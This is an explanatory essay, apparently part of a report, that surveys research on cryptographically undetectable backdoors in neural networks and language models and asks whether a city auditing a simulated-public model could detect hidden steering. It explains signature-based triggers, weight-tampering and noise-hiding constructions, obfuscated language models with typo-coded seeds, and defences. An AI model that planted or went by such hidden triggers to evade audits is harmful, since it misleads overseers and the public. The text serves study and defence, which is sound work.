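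Neither statistical nor computational undetectability implies the other, although "statistical" sounds stronger. A computationally undetectable backdoor might be obvious to someone with unlimited computing power, while a statistically undetectable one may give even a quick test a small but non-negligible advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues show that their own construction does. Such an advantage hardly matters to an auditor with a single published model, since an advantage of 0.01 would raise the chance of a correct verdict only from 50% to 50.5%.

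### Digital signatures

The backdoor that no questioner can detect relies on digital signatures, a standard tool for proving who sent a message. The signer generates two linked keys, a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits specific to the message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the two match. Software companies sign their updates so that computers can reject any that someone else has altered.

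A forger can copy an ink signature from one letter to another, but a digital signature depends on the content of the message, so it fails on any other text. Under the formal requirement, a forger may know the verification key and obtain signatures on as many messages of her choice as she has time for, but her chance of producing a valid signature on a new message must still be negligible. Signature schemes that meet this requirement exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is thought to be one, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

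### A backdoor that only the key holder can open

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler design, in which the trigger is a checksum, an arithmetic condition that a random input meets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At *n* = 128, a tester who tried a billion billion random inputs would have about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of meeting it. But the condition is written into the network, so anyone who reads the network can learn the condition and use it. A large enough collection of triggered inputs would also reveal it.

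Signatures remove that weakness because checking one takes only the verification key. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Its behaviour is

*h̃*(*x*) = the answer chosen by the key holder, if *x* contains a valid signature, and *h*(*x*) otherwise.

The secret key of the backdoor is the signing key, which is nowhere in the model.

Questioning the model cannot expose this backdoor, because the original model *h* and the backdoored model *h̃* give the same answer to every input without a valid signature. To tell them apart by asking questions, a tester would have to submit an input that contains one. The tester doesn't have the signing key, so this would be a forgery, and a tester who succeeded with more than negligible probability would have broken the signature scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, if one-way functions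 exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable.

This is worse for the city than the one-in-a-million trigger. An auditor can find that trigger with enough patience or a good guess about the wording, but neither helps when the trigger is a signature. Having a copy of the honest model would make a constant tilt easy to catch, but it doesn't help here either. If the auditor ran the same 10,000 agendas through both models with the same random seeds, all 10,000 pairs of results would match.

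The construction is also non-replicable. Suppose an outsider can request triggered versions of any inputs she chooses. A backdoor is non-replicable if these examples give her at most a negligibly better chance of making a new triggered input than someone who has only the model. The definition is comparative because people can find some inputs on which a slight change flips an ordinary classifier's answer, even without a key. Non-replicability would be valuable to the maker of a simulated public because a rival lobby that obtained a hundred triggered agendas still could not use them to write its own.

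An undetectable backdoor may still give the key holder no advantage, since outsiders might be able to do just as well without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor as meaningful only if the key holder can do something that no efficient outsider can.

### What a reader of the weights could notice

The proof covers only the model's answers, but a tester with the published weights can also inspect the network, which contains the mechanism that checks signatures. There is no reason to expect honest training on loans or debates to produce a signature checker, so a tester who recognises one can flag the model and win the white-box game. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the network, and they acknowledge that such a reader may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor.

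They show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so a maker could add one to a larger network without making it deeper. The result might look more like a naturally trained network than a general-purpose checker would. But they could not prove that the addition would go unnoticed, and they leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

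Even an auditor who has every weight and finds the signature checker has no efficient way to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because that would again require forging a signature. The auditor therefore could not show the city council a single steered debate. This would be a problem in a dispute with the maker, who might claim that the odd structure has an innocent purpose. The city should still be able to reject the model, because a consultation has no use for a hidden signature checker.

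The signature proof alone is therefore a reason to demand open weights rather than to doubt them, since no feasible amount of questioning would reveal this backdoor, but inspecting the network might. The proof does not establish how likely an inspection is to succeed. A checker could be hard to recognise among the billions of weights in a large language model.

Only backdoors that stay undetectable under white-box access give real reason to doubt that open weights would expose steering. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed some in 2022, but these cover far fewer models than the signature method does. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the signature method as applicable to any model and the white-box methods as limited to very specific training algorithms.

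### A working version for images

The 2022 construction was theoretical. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a backdoor for image classifiers and measured its effect on accuracy and speed. They placed a signature checker beside an ordinary network and hid a message and its signature in invisibly small changes to pixel values. When the checker finds a valid signature, it replaces the network's answer with a wrong one.

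Tests of the attack used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the clean model classified 92.26% of ordinary images correctly. The backdoored model scored 92.29% on images with a signature in the wrong place, as did the clean model. With a valid signature in the right place, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 0.80%. Random guessing would have given about 10%, so the backdoor was reliably forcing wrong answers. On ImageNet, accuracy was 80.11% for both the clean model and the backdoored model without a valid trigger, and 1.03% for the backdoored model with one. A single misplaced pixel in the signature was enough to prevent the backdoor from activating.

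An input must be large enough to hide the signature. Ngo and colleagues used two types of signature. The shorter one takes 512 bits, which fit into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. The longer one, designed to resist quantum computers, takes about 19,000 bits and fits only into the ImageNet photographs. An agenda for a simulated debate would have to carry the signature in its text, where hiding hundreds of bits is probably harder than in a photograph.

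The experiment confirms that the black-box attack works as the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence that publishing weights would fail to expose a backdoor. The checker is a separate block next to the network, so anyone who received the complete system could see it. If the maker published only the weights of the ordinary network, the backdoor would not be in them. Ngo and colleagues list the need for black-box access as a limitation and leave a white-box version to future work. They also use the mechanism for honest purposes, such as letting a model's owner prove that a stolen copy is theirs.

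### Undetectable compared with what, and by whom

A proof of undetectability compares a backdoored model with the output of some honest procedure, so what it shows can depend heavily on which procedure is chosen. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the 2024 paper even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which are programs scrambled so that nobody can read how they work. Hiding one scrambled program among others is a real mathematical result, but a city could refuse a model full of scrambled programs without knowing whether it had a backdoor. The comparison also leaves out any bias that the honest procedure itself produces, because the game tests only for what Backdoor adds. If Train already favours road charges, the clean and backdoored models both favour them.

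Testers in the black-box game see only answers, but real testers can also measure how long each answer takes. In experiments by Ngo and colleagues, extracting the longer signature from an image took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest network took to classify it. The program has to extract the data before it can check for a signature, so the delay could reveal the backdoor even on ordinary images, unless the maker found a faster method.

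Real testers may also come across a triggered input, which testers in the black-box game never receive. If the city publishes the exact agenda of a steered debate, an auditor can change one signed word and run the debate again. The signature no longer matches, so the result returns to what the original model would have given. A large change in the result after a trivial edit would be grounds for suspicion, although simulated publics can be sensitive to wording even without a backdoor. The black-box guarantee is therefore strongest before the maker has used the backdoor.

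The signature proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Most cryptographers believe they do, and if they did not, much of the security of online banking and software updates would fail too. A statistical proof can show that the two kinds of model look alike without such an assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues still need one to show that outsiders cannot find the special inputs, since a tester with unlimited time could try every candidate. The computational guarantees also describe only what happens as *n* grows. Working out how many years of computing a tester would need for a particular model requires a separate estimate of how hard the underlying problem is at that model's *n*.

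## Which networks can hide a backdoor from someone who has all the weights?

The maker needs tampered weights that look like untampered ones to escape a reader who could recognise a signature checker. This resemblance is hard to prove for trained weights, because nobody can write down how likely honest training is to produce a given set of them. But some networks also contain weights that the maker draws at random from a known distribution and never trains. For these weights, the resemblance can be defined exactly, and a maker can hide a pattern in them that is too faint for anyone else to find.

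In 2022, hiding a backdoor from someone who has all the weights worked only for networks with one hidden layer, a single layer of units between the input and the output. Two papers from 2026 extend this to deeper networks. One method adds random noise to a trained image classifier and hides the backdoor in the noise, while the other requires a first layer that stays random throughout training.

### Flipping every cosine at once

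The main white-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to random Fourier features, a cheap training method that dates from 2007. Each unit *i* in the hidden layer has a list of random weights, *g*ᵢ, with one weight for each number in the input *x*, and a random shift *b*ᵢ. The unit multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the products (the sum is written ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩) and computes

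cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)).

The maker draws the weights in *g*ᵢ from the standard normal distribution and keeps them fixed. Training sets only how much each unit counts towards a total. The network outputs yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

A cosine of this form stays the same when the sum inside it grows by a whole number, and changes sign when it grows by a half. For instance, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, while cos(2π × 0.6) and cos(2π × 3.6) are both −0.81. The backdoor's secret key is a list of numbers *k* for which ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half at almost every unit. Adding *k* to an input therefore flips the sign of those units' outputs. The total also changes sign, whatever weights training gave the units, which reverses the network's yes-or-no answer.

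The maker tampers only with the distribution of the random weights. If each unit's list of weights is plotted as a point in space, the untampered lists form a round cloud. The tampered lists look just as round from almost every side, but they bunch into thin parallel layers along the direction of the key, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Deciding whether a cloud has such layers, without knowing their direction, is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Anyone who could solve it efficiently could also find unusually short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on such vectors being infeasible to find.

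The guarantee holds even if the tester also has the training data and the random numbers that the maker used. The detection methods that the backdoor evades include one that researchers had already proposed, which looks for directions in which the numbers vary unusually. Even if a customer demanded a cryptographic proof that the maker had run the agreed training on the agreed data, the maker could supply a valid one, because it did run that training on that data. To catch the tampering, the customer would also have to control or check where the random numbers came from.

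However, this backdoor is easy to copy. The key holder adds the same *k* to every input, so anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key. That person could then flip the model's answers or demonstrate the backdoor to the city council. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the cosine backdoor would survive if someone trained the random weights further, as is usual in practice. They show that a maker can build the signature backdoor so that further training leaves it intact.

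The other white-box construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The maker again tampers only with the random weights, but hiding the backdoor relies on a different problem, Sparse PCA, in which the tester has to decide whether a cloud of random points is round or slightly stretched along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem. In that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a large group are friends, and then somebody may secretly make a small subgroup all friends with one another. If the subgroup is small enough, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this has been done. In the ReLU network, the key makes the numbers that enter the hidden layer vary more, which lets its holder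 push up the output.

### A working version in ordinary Python

Goldwasser and colleagues described the cosine backdoor in theorems and algorithms, without code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported a complete implementation in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026). It uses only NumPy and SciPy, two free Python libraries for numerical work, so the attack does not require specialised cryptographic software. For some steps, they had to work out mathematics that the original paper had not spelled out.

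They then compared the random weights and the answers of backdoored and clean models. They varied the share of input numbers that the key changes, in case a key that changes more of them was easier to detect, and found no evidence of a difference.

This is good evidence that a maker with ordinary programming skills could plant such a backdoor, but weaker evidence that nobody could find it. The tests were standard statistical ones, and a better test might detect a backdoor that passes them. Most of the reported results also use the implementation's default method of drawing weights, which only approximates the distribution in the proof. Collins and colleagues also wrote an exact method, which matched the theoretical formula to machine precision. They did not try to reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems, so confidence that the backdoor stays hidden still rests on the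 2022 proof.

### Can outsiders do better without the key?

According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations of the cosine network than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that manipulations made with the key change an input far less than naturally occurring ones do, but they did not analyse what a determined outsider could achieve.

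Suppose the network has 1,000 units and the input has 10,000 numbers. An outsider who has the weights can, for example, use linear algebra to look for a change *z* to the input such that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *z*⟩ is exactly one half at every unit, which flips the sign of every cosine exactly. This gives 1,000 equations with 10,000 unknowns, so there are many solutions. A computer can quickly find the shortest one, whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 0.17. In the version by Collins and colleagues, a key that changes *d* input numbers has length 2√*d*, so a key that changes 100 of them has length 20, over a hundred times the length of the outsider's change.

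The key still has one advantage in this example, because it changes only 100 numbers and the outsider changes nearly all of them. The calculation also assumes that the network has fewer units than inputs and that inputs can change by tiny fractions.

The objection weakens what the proof of undetectability implies for a simulated public, though the proof still holds. If anyone with the weights can flip the result, a maker gains little from a secret way to do so. An auditor could also find the weakness without a key, by showing how small a change reverses the answer. This would give her grounds to reject this kind of network for a consultation, even if the maker was honest.

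### Hiding a backdoor in a finished image classifier

A maker who wants to tamper with a modern network must work with weights that training has already set. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for image classifiers that people download from public collections such as Hugging Face. These classifiers have an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, followed by one or more layers that turn the list into a class such as "truck" or "frog". The attack changes only the later layers. It adds a component along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, and random noise in all directions to hide that component.

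The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness steps. The encoder turns this pattern into a signal along the secret direction, and the altered layers pass it on until the network assigns the picture to a class the attacker chose. Ordinary pictures have hardly any signal in that direction, so the network should treat them almost as before.

The proof compares this model with a reference model that has the noise but not the secret component. When the secret component is weak enough relative to the noise, telling the two models apart amounts to solving Sparse PCA. If that problem is as hard as most researchers believe, every efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider. Choudhary and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of negligible advantage, and the theorem gives no rate at which the advantage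 shrinks.

The experiments covered the attack on three types of network and three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures), SVHN (photographed digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column is the percentage of pictures containing the trigger that the network put into the attacker's class.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Attack success (%) |
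|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

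The attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. It was less reliable on the 43 classes of traffic signs, where its success rate varied widely from run to run. An attacker could discard the runs with low success rates before publishing the weights.

Choudhary and colleagues then applied three existing detectors, which try to reconstruct a possible trigger from the model. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. Each rate behind these averages comes from only ten models, so random guessing would also show some advantage. Across all nine configurations combined, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference models, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, so it may have detected a real difference, but it still missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models.

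### Measuring accuracy can expose some of these backdoors

A much simpler test, checking each model's accuracy, would have done better in several configurations. The noise alone lowered the reference models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points, whereas the backdoored models lost up to 9.1 points. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 94.3% (standard deviation 0.3 points) and the backdoored ones averaged 85.2% (standard deviation 5.2 points). Flagging every ResNet-18 model that scored below 93% on SVHN would have caught most of the backdoored models and almost no reference models.

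Measuring accuracy takes little computing, so these backdoors don't meet the theorem's definition of undetectable. The theorem concerns layers whose width grows without limit. In these experiments the layers were evidently too narrow, or the secret component too strong, for its conclusion to hold. The Vision Transformer is the more worrying case because it lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points of accuracy.

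An auditor who receives a single model cannot know exactly how accurate an untampered version would be, although a loss of nine points might stand out in a comparison with other networks of the same type. The maker could also recover lost accuracy by training the model further. One round of training on a small set of clean pictures raised the backdoored ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original 80.2%. The trigger still worked more than 99% of the time after 20 rounds. But further training changes the weights, so the proof no longer covers the retrained model.

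### May an auditor reject every noised model?

The proof treats the reference model, with its added noise, as honest. Makers do not ordinarily add random noise to a finished classifier, so an auditor might reject any classifier that contains it. This rule would have no advantage in the detection game, because it flags backdoored and reference models alike. In practice, it would catch every backdoor of this type and wrongly reject only models that hardly anyone makes.

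Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. Since the noise is too weak to change the classifications, the reference model is as clean as the original, and a detector that calls it backdoored is mistaken. Their argument doesn't depend on whether real training would produce the reference model. They want to show that no efficient detector can be right about every model, and a counterexample is enough to show that, as in other impossibility proofs in cryptography.

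The experiments largely support the claim that the noise is harmless. The original and reference models gave the same answer for 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures, depending on the configuration. The trigger worked about equally well on both, with a difference of at most 0.8 points, so the noise did not create a backdoor of its own.

The reply succeeds against anyone who claims to have a perfect backdoor detector, but a city can still require makers to submit models without unexplained noise, just as it can refuse a model full of scrambled programs. An honest maker would lose little by complying.

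The rule is hard to enforce. If the attacker started from a public model, the auditor can compare the two files and see which weights have changed. If the original is secret, she has to recognise random noise mixed into trained weights, and the theorem does not settle whether she can, because both of the models it compares contain noise. The attack therefore does not prove that a finished classifier with a backdoor can pass for one trained the way honest makers actually train them. An auditor does need a test for noise as well as a test for backdoors.

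### A random first layer that nobody trains

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa avoid the dispute about the reference model, because theirs comes from the same training procedure without any tampering. In return, they restrict the network. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is random and stays frozen during training. It turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*, using weights from the standard bell curve.
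2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so inputs that are far apart after the first layer stay reasonably far apart, and close ones stay close.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as the brightness values of a digital picture are.

Random layers that compress their input are a known technique for reducing the amount of data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. The second condition, that no later layer compresses, is more restrictive. It rules out most ordinary classifiers, which have to reduce many numbers to a handful of classes at the end. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the method on a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of sorting it into a class.

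The secret key is a list *z* of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, that the first layer turns into almost exactly zero. If *A* stands for the first layer, then

*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

for every input *x*. The inputs *x* and *x* + *z* are nearly identical after the first layer, and the later layers cannot pull them far apart.

Untampered first layers have such lists too. For *n* = 1,000,000 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of +1 and −1, and the layer has so few outputs by comparison that it maps some of these lists close to zero by chance. Finding one is infeasible if lattice problems are hard. The maker avoids the search by choosing the list first and then drawing a random layer that fits it. An auditor who looks for something foreign in the weights will find nothing, because the tampered layer has the same kind of weakness as an untampered one and differs only in that its maker knows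 where the weakness is.

### A worked example with a million inputs

The maker's method does leave a slight statistical trace. Some random layers have more of these lists than others, and a layer with twice as many is twice as likely to come out of the tampered procedure. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, the number of lists varies little from layer to layer, and the total variation distance between honest and tampered models is at most of order

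√(*m*/*n*),

leaving out constants and logarithms. For *m* = 10,000 and *n* = 1,000,000 this is √0.01, or 0.1. The best possible tester would then have an advantage of 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

Fitting the layer to the key makes the weights slightly smaller overall, so a simple test is to add up the squares of all the weights and flag the model if the sum is low. The sum averages 10 billion in an untampered layer of this size and about 10,000 less in a tampered one. But it varies by about 141,000 from one untampered layer to the next, so the test has an advantage of only about 0.03. A city usually has one model, and a tester would need more than 1,200 independently made models from the same maker to detect the tampering reliably.

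Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much the key helps its owner by the strength of the backdoor. They take the smallest distance between the outputs for two different inputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, and divide it by the distance that the key holder achieves. A strength above 1 means that the key is useful. If lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least of order

2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × *β*),

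where *β* measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the example, *n*/*m* is 100, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and √(*nm*) is 100,000. The strength is therefore about 10²⁵ divided by *β*.

Adding layers can greatly reduce the guaranteed strength. The units in this design pass on positive numbers unchanged but shrink negative ones, usually to a hundredth of their size, so in the worst case each layer multiplies *β* by 100. With twelve layers the guaranteed strength is about 13. With thirteen it is below 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees the maker any advantage. A maker could compensate with a narrower first layer. Cutting *m* to 1,000 raises the first factor to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and reduces the distance to about 0.03, but a layer that compresses more may discard information the network needs.

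The formula also assumes more precise arithmetic than computers normally use. In the example, the key would have to bring each output of the first layer to within about 10⁻²⁷ of zero. Ordinary high-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors would be far larger. The backdoor could still be strong in practice, but not by a factor of 10²⁵.

### A key that makes the model overlook a change

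The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Choudhary and colleagues let a small change to the input alter the answer. This backdoor instead makes inputs that should produce clearly different outputs produce nearly the same one. In a system that looks for matches, such as one that screens pictures, the key holder could use it to cause a false match or hide a real difference.

This backdoor is much less useful for steering a simulated public. A maker who wants to turn 48% support for a road charge into 52% needs to change the model's answer, but adding this key to the input leaves the answer unchanged. In the construction as proved, the key is also a random pattern, so adding it to an agenda would not produce another readable agenda. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a similar method could give the maker other or stronger forms of control. They also suggest an honest use, in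 which a developer reveals the key to prove that it trained a particular model.

The demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one example, the network placed a picture of an ankle boot much closer to its backdoored version than to a picture of another ankle boot. A simple classifier using the network's embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network that meets the three conditions can still be useful.

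However, that network was too small for the theorem to guarantee much. It had *n* = 784 and *m* = 256, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and the strength formula gives less than 1 even before dividing by *β*. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and leave the exact distance for such sizes to future work.

They also tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. With the key, they reduced the length of the layer's output to between 1.6 and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods without the key reached only 0.03 to 0.13. They put the backdoor's strength at about a billion. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the weights of a backdoored layer. But the backdoor is stronger than the theorem allows for so small a layer, so a tester with unlimited computing power might detect it. They think it plausible that no efficient tester could, but they have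 not proved it.

The table sets out what each construction achieves.

| Network | What the maker tampers with | Why a tester cannot find the backdoor | What the key holder can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of random Fourier features | The random weights | Continuous Learning With Errors is believed to be hard | Flip an answer by adding the key to the input | Outsiders can do better without the key, and one triggered example reveals it |
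| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | The random weights | Sparse PCA is believed to be hard | Push up the output | Only one hidden layer, and further training might remove the backdoor |
| Finished image classifiers with fully connected final layers | The final layers, with noise added as cover | Sparse PCA is believed to be hard | Push most triggered pictures into a chosen class | The honest reference model also contains added noise, and accuracy fell by up to 9.1 points |
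| Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | The random weights of the first layer | Honest and tampered models differ by a distance of order √(*m*/*n*), whatever the tester's computing power | Make a changed input yield nearly the same output | The key cannot choose the answer, and it is exclusive only if lattice problems are hard |

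## Do the proofs apply to the language models that would simulate a public?

The agents in a simulated public run on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The white-box proofs from 2022 and 2026 cover small networks, networks with a frozen random layer, and image classifiers. Two papers from 2024 cover language models. In both, the maker builds cryptography into the model instead of hiding a faint pattern among random weights.

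### Scrambling a model before its release

Obfuscation turns a program into another program that does the same job at a comparable speed but is very hard to understand. The cryptographic version, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if someone scrambles one of two equal-sized programs that return the same output for every input, no feasible test can tell which of the two was scrambled.

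In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues imagine makers who scramble every model before releasing it. An honest maker trains a network by any method, rewrites it as a circuit of logic gates, scrambles the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest maker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before scrambling it.

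This backdoor relies on a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a string twice as long that no feasible test can tell from a random one. The maker picks a secret seed of, say, 128 bits and stores only the resulting 256-bit string in the circuit. The circuit reads a candidate seed from each input and stretches it. If the result matches the stored string, a malicious model answers, and otherwise the honest model does.

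To see why nobody can find the lock, suppose the maker had stored a truly random 256-bit string instead. No feasible test could detect the difference. But 128-bit seeds can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a random string almost certainly has no matching seed. Without one, no input can trigger the malicious model, and the circuit behaves exactly like the honest model. Scrambling makes circuits that behave alike indistinguishable, so the scrambled backdoored model must look like a scrambled honest model. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that any training method followed by scrambling admits a white-box undetectable backdoor. For ordinary classifiers, they add a signature check that also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

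Text has no insignificant decimal places to alter, so the maker must hide the seed another way. The extension to language models assumes that the maker has a method of steganography, concealing a message inside an innocent-looking one. The paper's example is a dictionary of common typos, where the normal spelling of a word stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would then take 128 words, about half of them misspelled, and any careful reader of the agenda would notice. A usable code would have to be subtler, and Kalavasis and colleagues do not build one. They also leave out the signature check for language models, so they do not prove that someone who sees a triggered agenda could not copy the trigger.

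### Who would scramble an honest model?

A city could still refuse every scrambled model, but Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest companies have good reasons to scramble. Scrambling would protect trade secrets and private training data, and customers could run the model on their own hardware while learning only what they could learn from its answers. Microsoft distributes Office as machine code rather than source code for a similar reason.

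But obfuscating a model for this reason defeats the purpose of publishing its weights for inspection. According to the paper, obfuscation reduces white-box access to roughly black-box access, so the city should treat a published but scrambled model as a closed one. An auditor would probably recognise such a model at once, because a network that imitates scrambled logic gates would lack the regular layers of an ordinary transformer.

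The method is also a long way from use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as inefficient and far from practical. Cruder scrambling might be fast enough, but the proof would not cover it. Kalavasis and colleagues also think it unlikely that every training procedure admits a white-box undetectable backdoor, so they restrict themselves to scrambled models. As a defence, they suggest having another language model correct the typos in each prompt, though they expect a modified attack could defeat this.

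### A lock that an auditor can see but not open

In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. A backdoor is unelicitable if no feasible search can find an input that triggers it, even when the searcher has every weight. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) state in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

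So an auditor might find the component and reject the model without learning which agenda activates the backdoor, as with the signature checker from 2022. An audit that only tries to provoke bad behaviour, without examining the weights for odd components, would find nothing and might wrongly pass the model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes four easily confused tasks: detecting a backdoor, producing one input that triggers it, reconstructing the full rule for what counts as a trigger, and removing the behaviour without identifying that rule. A proof that one of these tasks is infeasible does not show that the others are.

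### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a further task. Because the 2022 proofs rule out judging every model in advance, they ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment it comes in. For the city, this would mean checking each agenda just before the debate. They define the task as a game:

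1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest yes-or-no function *f*.
2. A referee draws the trigger *x*\* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows *x*\*, writes a backdoored function *f*\* that gives the opposite answer on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with *x*\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

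Both functions must come from a class that the players know, such as all networks of a certain size. The trigger must be random, because if the attacker could pick it, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles and no defence would work.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by retraining. She collects random inputs, labels them with the suspect function's answers and learns a new function from them. The backdoor affects so few inputs that her sample probably contains none of them, so the new function probably gives the answer that *f* would have given on the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and rejects the input if the majority answer differs from the suspect function's answer.

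How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. The defender's chance of losing is of order *d* × ε. With *d* = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the argument of Christiano and colleagues uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and guarantees that she wins about 98.5% of the time. Defence is as hard as learning in the sense that *d* also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class.

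However, the general strategy takes exponential time. A defender with limited computing time can quickly defend any class that she can learn quickly, but some classes are easy to defend and infeasible to learn. Christiano and colleagues construct a somewhat contrived example using an idealised random function.

Decision trees are a more natural example of an easily defended class. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result leads to another check or to a final yes or no. The defender counts the checks made on a suspicious input and rejects the input if there are too many. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, the tree has 1,000 end points, and the backdoor may change at most one output in 2⁶⁰. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an end point 30 or more checks deep. But the original and backdoored trees must make at least 60 checks on the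 trigger between them, because otherwise they would disagree on too many inputs. The original tree almost certainly makes fewer than 30, since the trigger is a random input. The backdoored tree therefore makes more than 30, and the defender rejects the trigger after running the tree once.

Circuits of logic gates are at the other extreme. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no fast defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a scrambled program whose answers look random, flips its answer on the trigger, and scrambles it again. The defender cannot use the other answers to predict the original answer on the trigger.

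Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast defence can work for every possible network. A transformer produced by ordinary training might still be easier to defend, as decision trees are. Christiano and colleagues hope for more defences that examine how a function computes its answer. But they also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula with a hidden exception that leaves no rare pattern at any single gate.

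The attack results apply to a simulated public better than the defence results do. The defences rely on the trigger being random, but a maker who plans to steer a particular debate can choose it. The attack on circuits works even with a random trigger, so a maker who can choose the trigger can do at least as well.

### Planting a backdoor through ordinary training

Makers of language models normally shape behaviour by training on examples, and Kaneko shows that makers cannot insert cryptographic backdoors this way. In the attack he studies, the maker labels training inputs as triggered or not and pairs the triggered ones with a planted response. If a model can learn the trigger rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many can run the same training and learn the rule too. The maker therefore cannot train a model to follow a rule that nobody can feasibly learn from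 examples.

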